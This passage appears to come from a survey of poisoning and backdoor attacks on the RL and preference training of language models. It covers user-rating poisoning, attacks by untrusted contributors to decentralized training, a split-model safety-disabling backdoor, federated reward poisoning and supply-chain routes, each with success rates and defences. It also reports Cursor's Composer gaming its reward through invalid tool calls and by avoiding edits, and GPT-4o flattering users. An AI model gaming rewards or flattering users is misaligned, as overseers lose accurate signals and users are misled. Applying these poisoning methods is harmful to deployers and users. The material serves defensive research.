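The random choice lets the user obtain a false statement the model would not normally make. It also makes the rating more effective, because training can hardly raise the probability of an answer the model already gives every time. Hillel and colleagues found that models mostly comply. GPT-5 gave the attacker's statement 43% of the time, and the two smaller models they attacked gave it 47% and 68% of the time. To extend the effect to normal conversations, the user can add the question other people are likely to ask, such as what a certain animal is.

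The main experiments used Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They tried to make the model treat a fictional animal as real, repeat false financial news, and write code that skips a standard security check when it contacts a website. They then tested whether it chose a correct or a poisoned answer, and followed up with similar open-ended questions.

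| Attacker's aim | Poisoned answer chosen from two | Poisoned open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional animal | 65% (5% before the attack) | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

General knowledge scores hardly changed, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

The insecure code is the most worrying result, because the model wrote it without being shown it as an option. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write both versions of the code, so training only had to make the insecure one more likely, whereas teaching it a new fact meant overriding what it had already learned. To get the false claims into open-ended answers, they had to poison 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and one user could hardly supply half of a company's feedback. Even then, only 16% of the answers contained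 the claims.

In the same experiments, the attack was much weaker when the attacker could not control the model's replies. When the researchers wrote the 200 poisoned examples directly into the training set, 93% of the model's open-ended answers repeated the false claim. When they used only prompts and ratings, the same number of examples had almost no effect on open-ended answers about the fictional animal.

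The size of the effect also depends on the training method. Under DPO, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% on the two-option test, measured against the original model, and 5% in open-ended answers. They call this comparable to KTO, but the effect is several times smaller than KTO's. The weakness is therefore not unique to KTO, but a company could greatly reduce the damage by its choice of method.

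### Do honest ratings dilute the attack?

A few malicious ratings can influence a model even when honest ratings far outnumber them. In the financial news test, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback on unrelated subjects does not counteract them.

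Theoretical work by Nika and colleagues, summarised in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, seems to contradict this. It finds that the number of comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset grows in proportion to the dataset's size. Both results may be right, because they concern different goals. Nika and colleagues' attacker wants to impose a whole target policy, so all the honest data about other behaviour can work against it. Only feedback on the same subject works against a claim about one company or one line of code. If so, dilution would protect popular subjects better than obscure ones, but Hillel and colleagues did not test that.

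They also did not test the attack on a live service. A program assembled the conversations and assigned the ratings, and every poisoned example reached the training set. A real company would train on only part of its feedback. If it picked one conversation in a hundred at random, the attacker would need about 10,000 ratings to get 100 into the training set.

### Companies that train on live users

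Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has described a system in which user behaviour reaches the model within hours. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company trains its coding model, Composer, in a repeating cycle:

1. Users work with the current version, generating billions of tokens.
2. Cursor converts their reactions into rewards. Its published measures of success include whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply.
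3. The company updates all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to look for serious declines in quality.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between groups of users, an updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

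A malicious Composer user would have more kinds of influence than the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*. The user supplies the project files and instructions that form the state, and the user's replies affect the next state. By keeping bad edits and complaining about good ones, the user could also influence the reward. This influence covers only the user's own sessions, a very small part of billions of tokens. The most diluted test by Hillel and colleagues still had one poisoned example for every hundred honest ones. But a short cycle lets an attacker check several times a day whether an attack is working and adjust it, as the adaptive attackers in earlier sections do.

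Jackson and colleagues describe two occasions when Cursor's model, Composer, exploited a flaw in its reward, though they report no malicious users. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to avoid low rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and corrected the reward.

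Meta gives user ratings a less direct role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions of its model. Meta selected a sample of user conversations, and trained annotators compared possible replies. The main reward came from these comparisons, because Nie and colleagues found users' own signals too noisy even after extensive filtering. Meta also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help select examples for further training. A thumbs-up therefore does not directly become a reward, though a user of such a system can still influence which conversations the annotators see.

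### The GPT-4o update

User ratings can distort a model even when nobody is attacking it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The GPT‑4o update introduced a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including ones to memory and training data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other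 changes.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and decided to trust the positive results. OpenAI also judged the user trial partly by the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had helped train the model, so a model that had learned to please its raters was likely to pass.

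The case shows that user ratings can change a major product for everyone and that the change can pass several layers of testing. It does not show that a small group of attackers could have done the same. The ratings came from ordinary users across ChatGPT and shared a mild bias, whereas attackers would have to create a bias with far fewer accounts.

### What filters, account limits and release tests would have to catch

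A filter for poisoned tasks has to examine the content of each task and of the answers that earn high rewards. Guo and colleagues found that the overall reward looked normal during training while harmful answers steadily became more common in the poisoned tasks, so a company that watched only the averages would miss the attack. Running a safety classifier over the highest-scoring answers would have a good chance of detecting harmful text, since the model has to produce that text during training in order to learn from it. Guo and colleagues did not test this check.

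User feedback needs different filters. Meta removes prompts with nearly identical meanings, which could eliminate many copies of the same *LLM Hypnosis* request. But Hillel and colleagues got similar results with several wordings, so an attacker could easily avoid a filter that looked for one phrase. A better sign of the attack on facts is a highly rated answer that the user had already written out in the prompt. Checking for this would catch the insecure code attack less easily, because there the user only names an option and the model writes the program.

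Discarding suspicious examples can also create new problems, as happened with Cursor's invalid tool calls. A model or user that can predict what the filter will remove may use it to keep low ratings out of the training data.

Account limits have to restrict the number of examples that reach training. A limit of ten ratings per account would be a minor obstacle, because an attacker who needs 200 ratings could use 20 accounts. The company would also have to look for groups of accounts that praise the same unusual claim. Meta allows no single character to supply more than 3% of its selected conversations, but it designed this limit to keep the training data varied. That is also three times the share of poisoned examples in the most diluted *LLM Hypnosis* test.

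Before each release, the company has to test for changes in specific answers, because neither the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* nor the poisoned tasks noticeably lowered general scores. The company does not know what an attacker wanted to insert, but it knows which subjects appear in its feedback. It could take questions on those subjects, remove any instructions about how to answer, and compare the old and new models' replies. This could reveal a new false claim or a sudden preference for insecure code, but it would reveal a backdoor only if one of the questions happened to contain the trigger. To catch backdoors, the company has to rely mainly on checking the data before and during training. With a new version every five hours, as at Cursor, it would have to automate most of this work.

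## Training shared among untrusted computers

To edit a single victim's buffer, an attacker has to break into the training machine or get the owner to install a tampered package. Some projects invite outsiders to do part of the training, because enough processors in one place would cost too much or because participants want to keep their data private. A contributor to such a project can influence the victim's updates without breaking into anything.

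What a contributor can change depends on what it supplies. In the table, "gradient" means the list of numbers the training program uses to determine which way, and how strongly, to move each of a model's weights.

| Contribution | The outsider's job | What the outsider can change |
|---|---|---|
| Generated answers | Download the current model, answer tasks with it and send the answers back | Part of the replay buffer |
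| One stage of a split model | Store and train a block of the model's layers, and exchange intermediate results with the holders of neighbouring blocks | The weights of that block |
| Gradients or model weights | Train a complete copy of the model on private data and send back the result | A share of every combined update |

### How INTELLECT-2 checked outside work

In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained a language model with 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming tasks, using processors that belonged to outsiders. According to *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), outsiders generated the answers and a trusted cluster computed every update. Generation took about 4.5 times as much computing as the updates, so outsiders did most of the computing while the company kept control of the weights.

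Trusted validators ran several checks on the answers that came in:

- **The right model.** With each answer, the worker sent a compressed record of the model's internal values, which Prime Intellect calls a TOPLOC proof. A validator fed the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compared the values. This can be up to 100 times faster than writing the answer.
- **Plausible tokens.** The validator looked at the probabilities the model gave to the chosen tokens. Text from a smaller, cheaper model contains too many tokens that the large model considers unlikely.
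- **A proper ending.** An answer had to reach the maximum length or stop where the model gave stopping a probability above 0.1, so workers could not save effort by cutting answers short.
- **Assigned tasks.** A formula based on the worker's address chose its tasks, so it could not pick easy ones.
- **Sensible values.** Reported numbers, including rewards, had to lie within set limits.

Validators tested a random selection of the workers' files. If a file failed, the system rejected it, penalised the worker and expelled that worker from the pool.

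Most of these checks target workers who cheat to save computing, but a poisoner would be willing to do all the required computing and more. A poisoner could write an answer by hand and then run it through the correct model to produce genuine internal values. The check on token probabilities would probably catch an answer written entirely this way, but a few inserted words barely change the overall pattern of probabilities in an answer thousands of tokens long. Jaghouar and colleagues report no test against deliberate poisoning.

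The rewards are a more obvious gap. Prime Intellect states that the outside workers also computed the rewards for their own answers. A limit on reported values would catch a reward of 50, but not a reward of 1 for a wrong answer. Jaghouar and colleagues do not describe a trusted machine grading the answers again. Without that step, a worker could choose the reward as well as write to the buffer.

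Every worker also received the model's weights, usually about two training steps old. An attacker could therefore test attacks on an almost exact copy of the victim and follow its progress as closely as the adaptive reward attacker that reads the learner's table.

### Correct answers with something extra

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested what a dishonest contributor can achieve by manipulating only the answers it shares. Their system has no central coordinator. Each participant trains its own copy of a model with GRPO on RLVR tasks, receives everyone's answers and grades them itself, so a contributor gains nothing by lying about rewards. Participants check only each answer's format and final result.

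In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward for answers to the same question, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. The update weights every token in the answer by this one number, regardless of which parts earned the reward. If a correct solution begins with "All hail to the thief", the update makes that phrase more likely along with the arithmetic.

Suppose a question gets 12 answers. The attacker supplies three correct ones that contain the phrase, and the honest models get all nine of theirs wrong. A quarter of the answers are then correct, so each poisoned one has an advantage of about 1.7. More generally, if a share p of the answers is poisoned and correct and the rest are wrong, the total push towards the phrase is proportional to

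p × √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p)).

This is largest when half the answers are poisoned, but it is still 80% of the maximum when one fifth are. The attack weakens as the honest models improve, because their correct answers raise the mean and receive the same positive advantage without containing the phrase.

Blagoev and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one of them controlled by the attacker. Each training step used 32 questions with 12 answers each. Three of the attacks used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and the code attack used mathematics problems that the model solves by writing a program. The results are averages over five runs of 100 steps.

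| Attacker's aim | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|
| Insert a fixed phrase | Almost 100% of answers within about 40 steps |
| Claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% of relevant answers |
| Import a code library the attacker could own | Over 50% of programs |
| Write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled |

None of these is a backdoor, since the behaviour needs no trigger. Anyone who read a few answers would spot the phrase. The library is more dangerous because it can do arithmetic correctly during training and testing, and its owner can add malicious code after people start using the model. However, the honest models' rewards fell markedly during the code attack, which might alert the participants.

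The false equation shows that checking the final result guarantees little. The attacker's solutions contain the false sum, but their later steps continue as if the sum had been done correctly, so the final answer is right and earns the full reward. The honest models learned the false sum and often used it, which made them worse at those questions.

The attacker starts with model solutions and the answer key, which participants in this kind of system need for grading. Withholding the key doesn't help much. Blagoev and colleagues had the attacker generate several solutions and treat the most common result as correct, and the two attacks they tried this way worked about as well as they did with the key.

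A quarter of the participants is a large share, and how well an attack works with fewer depends on who chooses the questions. The phrase attack fails at very low shares when all participants answer the same questions. But when each participant picks its own questions and supplies all the answers to them, the attacker also controls what its poisoned answers compete against, and the equation attack hardly weakens as the attacker's share falls. The equation attack needs questions that naturally involve adding or multiplying 2 and 2, and it would be much harder to find enough of these if tasks were assigned, as they are in INTELLECT-2.

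### Two filters and the attack they miss

The first defence that Blagoev and colleagues tried relies on all participants having the same model. The model always picks each token of an answer from the 50 most likely, so a recipient can run an incoming answer through its own copy and reject it if any token falls outside the top 50. This stopped the phrase and the code library but not the false equation, because "5" is likely enough after "2 + 2 =" to be in the top 50.

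The other defence works even if the models differ. It uses a separate model with 14 billion parameters as a judge, which writes criticisms of each answer and then accepts or rejects it. Rejected answers get a reward of 0. The judge stopped the phrase and the library too. The false equation spread for the first 50 steps, and then the honest models unlearned it.

Neither filter stopped the needlessly long answers. The attacker asked the shared model the same question 80 times and submitted the longest correct reply, so every token was one the model might have chosen and every step was sound. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task. INTELLECT-2 already used a similar measure, giving each task a target length and subtracting 0.0003 from the reward for every token above or below it. A correct answer that was 1,000 tokens too long would lose 0.3, as long as whoever calculated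 the reward was honest.

The judge accepted only 1.5% of answers with the false equation and 3.8% of those with the phrase, but it also rejected a quarter of the good solutions. Its success depended heavily on how it was set up. When it did not write out its reasoning, it accepted 86% of the answers with the phrase. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 37% of the answers with the phrase, often because it assessed the mathematics and disregarded the irrelevant words.

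Using the model being trained as the judge of incoming answers failed completely. GRPO rewarded it for high-scoring answers and never for catching bad ones, so it learned to accept everything. None of the attackers tried to evade the filters, for instance by adding text to their answers to get the judge to approve them.

### Deciding the random choices in advance

A contributor can hide a poisoned answer among honest ones because a language model's output is partly random. If the random numbers were public and every machine calculated identically, anyone with the same model could regenerate each answer and reject any that didn't match. In practice, processors round numbers differently and contributors' models may be a few updates old, so honest answers may not match either.

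Fanucci and El Hassani (2026), in *Gumbel Substitution*, describe a version that tolerates these differences. For every position in an answer, the coordinator fixes a random number G for each possible token. The contributor adds G to the token's score ℓ, the logarithm of its probability up to a constant, and must choose the token with the highest total. If G comes from a particular distribution, named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, this is equivalent to ordinary random sampling. The trainer repeats the calculation with its own model to find

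v\* = the token with the highest ℓ + G,

and trains on v\* even if the contributor chose something else. The contributor's text still serves as the context for later tokens.

This should prevent the phrase attack, although Fanucci and El Hassani did not test it. Where the attacker writes "All hail to the thief", the training target is whatever the trainer's model would have written there, so the update doesn't reinforce the phrase. The scheme also limits the search for long answers, because the random numbers are fixed and an attacker can't ask for 80 replies and keep the longest. The attacker can only withhold a whole group of 16 answers and lose its payment for them.

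The coordinator also grades every answer itself. It drops an answer if any token is extremely improbable, or if fewer than 90% of the tokens match its own choices at the positions where the model has a real choice. An attacker can still steer an answer within these limits, and because it can work out the later random numbers in advance, it can choose its early tokens accordingly. Fanucci and El Hassani acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover such an attacker.

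They tested the scheme on Reliquary, an open network they run that pays contributors for each accepted token. A 9-billion-parameter model trained for 11 days on answers from 161 accounts, and the trainer replaced 1.21% of the tokens. Early in the run, the checks rejected eight groups from a source that was either faulty or forging its answers. In 70 other groups, a later check found that the trainer's own token choices would have changed the reward. The contributors were not paid for those groups, but the model had already learned from them because that check runs after the update.

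### Controlling one stage of a split model

When a model is too large for one machine, participants can divide its layers into consecutive stages. Each participant processes the previous stage's output and passes the result on. A participant in the middle sees only lists of numbers, not the original text or the model's answers.

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls only one stage of a language model can plant a backdoor. The attacker held one middle stage of a four-stage model with 1 billion parameters and had no control over the training data. The backdoor disables the model's safety training when a trigger word appears in the prompt. With the trigger present, the trained model answered 94% of unsafe requests, compared with about 20% for a model trained without the attack. The attack hardly changed the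 model's performance on the task the participants meant to teach. After a further round of safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of unsafe requests.

The attacker needs the original model, which participants in open projects normally have, and must know which layers it will hold. Filtering the data or the rewards would not reveal the attack, because both are genuine. Ersoy and colleagues leave defences to later work. One possible defence is to have a second participant repeat some of a stage's updates from the same inputs and compare the weights, though this means doing that work twice.

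Ersoy and colleagues ran the experiment with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, because it suits split models better than RL does. They did not test the attack with RL but expect it to work there too, which is plausible because the attacker edits weights directly.

Outsiders have already held stages of a large model, though not to train it. For a project named SYNTHETIC-2, Prime Intellect split a model among contributors whose machines generated data for later RL. More than 1,250 processors joined in three days. Because these contributors only ran the model, they could not have changed its weights this way. A dishonest contributor could only have tried to corrupt the data, and Prime Intellect used TOPLOC proofs to check the computations.

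### Federated reinforcement learning

In federated RL, each member trains a copy of the same policy in its own environment and shares the policy but not the experience. A group of hospitals or robot owners might use it to learn together without exchanging records. One round runs as follows:

1. A central server sends the current policy to all n members.
2. Each member trains it for a few steps on its own experience.
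3. The members return their altered policies.
4. The server combines them, usually by averaging the weights, and starts again.

The server can't inspect any member's experience, so a member can falsify its rewards with little risk that anyone will notice the false records themselves. Ma, Etesami and Rathi designed such an attack in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*. The malicious member calculates which change to its rewards would reduce its own training objective fastest, then shifts them in that direction by a total of at most ε.

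Many RL algorithms also train a critic, a network that estimates future reward, and some federations share it too. An attacking member that trained its critic only on false rewards would soon be unable to tell which changes do harm. Ma and colleagues therefore give it two critics. It trains a private critic on the true rewards to guide the attack, and a public critic on the false rewards to send to the server.

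Averaging dilutes the damage because a change to one member's policy changes the average of n members' policies by only 1/n as much. In simulated control tasks, one malicious member with ε set to 1 could noticeably harm federations of up to three or four members, but not larger ones. With ε at 100, one member could harm a federation of 100. The damage stayed about the same as long as the ratio of malicious to honest members did, so a larger federation takes proportionally more attackers to harm equally.

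Ma and colleagues also tested a server that gives less weight to members it considers unreliable. The weighting reduced the damage in three simpler tasks but failed in Half Cheetah. They take the failure as evidence that the attack threatens real applications, but one failure in a simulator is weak support for that claim.

They say an attacker could buy a connected device, join the federation and feed false signals to the device's sensors. But their attack also requires the current policy, the member's complete experience and a second critic, and the attacker has to send the server a critic it made itself. Someone with that much control of a device could probably send the server any policy they liked. Someone who could only interfere with a sensor would have far less information for choosing the false rewards.

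### Can false data do everything a false gradient can?

A member that sends arbitrary gradients seems much more powerful than one that trains honestly on false data. In simple models the difference can disappear. Suppose a model predicts a reward as a weight w times an input x, and training minimises ½(wx − y)², where y is the recorded reward. The gradient is

(wx − y)x.

If w and x are both 1, an honest record of the reward, y = 1, gives a gradient of 0. An attacker can submit a gradient of 20 by recording a reward of −19 instead. With more weights, the attacker can also choose the inputs and produce any gradient it wants from a single false record.

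Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a much more general result in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022), where "Byzantine" describes participants who may send anything at all. They showed that false data can reproduce the effect of any gradient attack in personalised federated learning, in which each member has its own model and the system keeps these models close to a shared one. The proof assumes that the system learns reliably, so that a member who supplies enough data generated by some model will end up with approximately that model. An attacker can then pick a model whose pull on the shared one does the intended damage, and invent data that fit it.

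Deep RL has no such guarantee, and the rules for valid data can restrict the attacker further. If rewards in the example above must lie between 0 and 1, the false record can produce a gradient of at most 1. In the policy-gradient algorithms that Ma and colleagues attack, a member who can falsify only its rewards can change how strongly the update encourages or discourages each recorded action, but cannot add actions that it never took.

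GRPO restricts the attacker in a similar way. In a group of G answers, no answer's advantage can exceed √(G − 1), or about 3.3 for 12 answers, however the grader scores them. An attacker who contributes answers must therefore supply many of them to move the model far in the direction it wants. A federated member who sends weights directly faces no such limit unless the server imposes one.

### How large a share one attacker can hold

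In *Back to the Drawing Board*, also from 2022, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research on federated learning assumes unrealistically strong attackers. A production system may have millions of members, such as mobile phones, and its server uses only a small random selection in each round. To control as large a share of members as research papers commonly assume, an attacker would need an enormous number of devices. They found that federated learning withstood poisoning well under conditions they consider realistic, even with simple defences such as a limit on the size of each member's update. They studied attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy, so their conclusion does not extend to backdoors, and their experiments did not involve RL.

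Their objection applies to the small-budget attack by Ma and colleagues, which needs about a quarter of the members. It does not contradict Farhadkhani and colleagues, who study what a member can do through its data, not how many members an attacker could control.

The objection is much weaker for open networks that train language models, because these are far smaller. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name or alias. Reliquary had at most 73 accounts active at once for most of its run, and one person could own several. Influence in such networks depends more on computing power than on the number of members, so a single well-equipped contributor might supply a quarter of the answers, the share that Blagoev and colleagues tested. The main obstacle is the computing power required. If the checks forced an attacker to generate answers with the real model, supplying a quarter of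 them for a run like INTELLECT-2 would take slightly more computing than all of the run's updates.

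## Which kinds of access attackers have in real deployments

Contributors to an open training network do not need to break in, but most companies train their models on machines that outsiders are not supposed to reach. Rathbun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can edit such a machine's memory. Xu argues that attackers who need this much access and knowledge pose only a limited threat in practice. Both mean that such access is rare. A further objection is that an attacker who had it would have better uses for it than poisoning the model.

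### Why an intruder might not bother with poisoning

An intruder who can edit the replay buffer can usually also copy or replace the finished model. A copy is enough for an attacker who wants money or trade secrets. An attacker who wants to control how the victim's system behaves has to change the model, but can edit it directly rather than poison its training. InfrectroRL does this in minutes, and its backdoors worked more reliably than TrojDRL's.

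Poisoning might still be worth the effort if its effects survived retraining, but they survive training from scratch only if the poison sits in something the company uses again, such as a software package, a simulator or a collection of tasks. A company that trains a new model discards any file the intruder replaced, and it also discards the old replay buffer because a reinforcement learner gathers new experience in every run. If the company keeps training the poisoned model, a backdoor can persist, as the one that Ersoy and colleagues planted in a split model often did. Edited weights can be just as hard to remove, since InfrectroRL also withstood attempts at repair.

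Poisoning can also get past checks on the model file. When training ends, the company might record a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the contents do. The check would catch a model swapped in later but not a poisoned one, because the company's own program produced the poisoned file. This advantage matters only to an attacker who loses access before training ends, because one who is still on the machine can edit the weights before the company calculates the checksum.

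Attackers have the most reason to poison a model when they have no access to its weights. An employee who writes tasks or reward rules may have no permission to change a model file, and a wrong answer key looks like an honest mistake. The developer of a simulator, a company that sells training tasks and an ordinary user cannot replace the model either. The objection that an attacker could replace the model instead of poisoning it therefore applies strongly to attacks that need full control of the training machine, but very little to attacks by suppliers, users and employees with limited permissions.

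### In-house training and rented machines

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry to find out how often outsiders have the access that researchers assume. Of these, 71.6% said third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said the data were public. Only 4.7% gave third parties access to the training data and the model's inputs, both of which a backdoor attack requires.

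Private training data can still come from public sources, where an outsider could alter it before the company collects it. Among respondents with inaccessible data, 47.1% used no public sources, but at least 42% used some, and 10% took more than three quarters of their data from them. Respondents who knew more about AI, and companies with more mature AI projects, relied less on public data, but knowledge of AI security made no detectable difference.

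Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume attackers have more access than is realistic. They cite a review in which 13 of 16 poisoning studies and 20 of 32 backdoor studies altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Few respondents took that much of their data from public sources. This criticism does not apply to the many backdoor attacks on RL that alter 1% of training steps or less, but it does apply to some of the reward attacks, which let the attacker alter up to 20% of steps. In RL, getting the right kind of access is usually harder for an attacker than getting enough of it. For example, anyone can put a misleading image on a public website, but that does not let them change the rewards in a company's buffer.

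The survey covers machine learning in general and does not report RL results separately. Grosse and colleagues collected the answers between April and July 2023, before the current trade in RL tasks developed, and respondents could report only the access they knew about. Grosse and colleagues also mention earlier reports of poisoning in industry, but do not say whether any victim was a reinforcement learner. Such reports depend on respondents recognising the attack they are asked about. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) tested this by asking about an invented threat, training data that delete the model, alongside real ones.

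An outsider who altered a company's private training would normally see none of the learner's experience or progress. The attacker would find out whether the attack had worked only when the company released the model. If the company used the model only internally, the attacker might never find out.

Training on rented machines adds the cloud provider to the list of possible attackers. Depending on how the provider isolates its customers' work, its administrators may be able to read and change the buffer, the reward code and the weights, and watch the attack take effect. But like any other intruder with this access, they could simply copy or edit the model, so they may have little reason to poison its training. A provider caught copying or editing a model would also lose its customers' trust. A single bribed employee seems more likely than a company policy of poisoning, though both are conjecture.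 Thieves have certainly looked for customers' cloud passwords, and a stolen one might give similar access.

### Hijacked software packages

In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 88.8% of respondents built their models partly with open-source code. Most Python developers install such code from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository. In March 2026, attackers used an exposed publishing token to upload malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular library that connects applications to AI services.

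According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), PyPI quarantined the compromised LiteLLM releases after 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM normally receives about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 in that period. Nearly half of all installations therefore fetched the newest version automatically.

Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* describes an attack aimed at stealing credentials. The attackers' code collected passwords, encryption keys and cloud logins, tried to spread through clusters of machines, and installed backdoors. "Backdoor" here has its older meaning of a way for an intruder to return to a computer, rather than hidden behaviour in a model.

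The second malicious version of LiteLLM ran whenever any Python program started on the infected machine. If that program was training a reinforcement learner, the attackers' code would have run inside the training process, even if the process never used LiteLLM. From there it could in principle have changed the buffer or the rewards, as TrojanentRL does. This is an inference from how the malware started, and the reports describe only theft and efforts to keep access.

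In a second case, closer to the training loop, attackers published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training neural networks, on 30 April 2026. According to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*, the attackers had taken over the publisher's account, and the code gathered developers' credentials and published further infected packages. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Pytorch-Lightning package* includes a notice from the library's maker, Lightning AI, that also describes the code as a tool for harvesting credentials.

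*LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers compromised LiteLLM again in October, using stolen login tokens both to submit malicious packages and to approve them. After the March attack, PyPI had advised developers to require a review before each release, but a review gives little protection when the attacker can also approve the release. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a similar attack in November, in which hackers published two login-stealing versions of a Microsoft package in about half an hour.

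A hijacked package is better suited to theft than to poisoning. Malware can steal passwords the first time it runs, so it can succeed even if the hijack lasts only a few hours. A poisoner's code has to stay in place while the victim trains, which may take days or weeks, and victims will try to remove it once they hear about the attack. A thief can also use or sell the passwords immediately, while a poisoner has to wait for the finished model and then, for a backdoor, arrange for the trigger to appear.

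Someone who wants to poison learners would do better to publish a useful package, such as a simulator that runs the Daze attack, and maintain it honestly in every other respect. They could do this for years. The simulator need not steal anything or contact another computer, so a scanner that looks for those signs would probably miss it. But the developer would not see the results of training without adding code to send them back, and would profit only by finding a robot that uses the poisoned policy. Rathbun and colleagues demonstrated the attack on learners in their own laboratory, and the hijacked packages show that attackers can get malicious code onto many developers' machines, but neither finding is a known case of a poisoned simulator in a real deployment.

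PyPI recommends that developers wait about three days before installing a new release, which would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions in March. It also recommends a lock file, which lists the exact packages to install and a checksum for each. Neither precaution would stop a simulator that was malicious from the beginning. The simulator would still be available after three days, and the lock file would ensure that the victim installed the same malicious version every time.

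### The trade in training environments

Companies that train language models with RL also buy tasks and environments from suppliers. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that sell to them. A typical product is a copy of a shopping site, a spreadsheet program or a code repository, with tasks for the model to do in it. Each task comes with a grader, usually a program or another language model, that scores the result.

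A dishonest supplier has more power than the developer of a Daze simulator because the supplier writes the model's instructions, decides how the simulated software responds to each action, and provides the rule for calculating the reward.

Such an attack could be profitable. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. The 200 poisoned tasks in *Backdoors in RLVR* would sell for $40,000 to $400,000 at those prices. A supplier can also sell the same tasks to several companies, unless one buys exclusive rights, which cost four to five times as much.

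The size of the market is uncertain. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments. A buyer spending either amount probably mixes tasks from many suppliers, so 200 tasks would make up much less of its training data than the 2% that Guo and colleagues tested.

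A supplier has a lot to lose, since its contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter, but the contractors it hires have less at stake. Interviewees said that finding experts to write tasks was easier than managing them and checking their work, and one asked how a supplier could be sure that its contractors were not using a language model to do the job. A contractor who writes both a task and its grader controls nearly everything about that task. Deliberate flaws would also be hard to tell from accidental ones because, according to one researcher, many environments are buggy copies of websites and are useless for training.

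Customers check what they buy, mainly for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task properly. They also want tasks of suitable difficulty, and several interviewees mentioned a minimum success rate of 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Measuring this means running a model on the task many times, which produces successful answers that a reviewer could read before training begins. But a reviewer who only checks whether the model tricked the grader can miss a grader that the supplier designed to reward bad behaviour, so the reviewer also has to ask what behaviour the task reinforces.

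Suppliers often cannot see how customers use their products. One founder said it would be hard to tell whether customers used the products for RL or to collect example answers for the model to imitate. A malicious supplier would probably have to wait until the customer released a model and then test the trigger on it, which is much easier with a public chatbot than with a robot in a private building.

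An attacker could also break into a supplier. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor, which provides training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the March attack on LiteLLM. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. In a letter to people affected, Mercor confirmed that an intruder had downloaded data from its systems. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), citing WIRED, says that Meta paused work with the company.

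These accounts describe theft, and none mentions altered training data. An intruder who can download a supplier's files may not be able to change them. Theft could still help an attacker poison training later. Barber and Denain list Mercor among the companies that sell RL environments, and a stolen environment would contain the tasks and grading rules an attacker needs to practise on a copy of the victim. No source reports that anyone has used stolen data this way.

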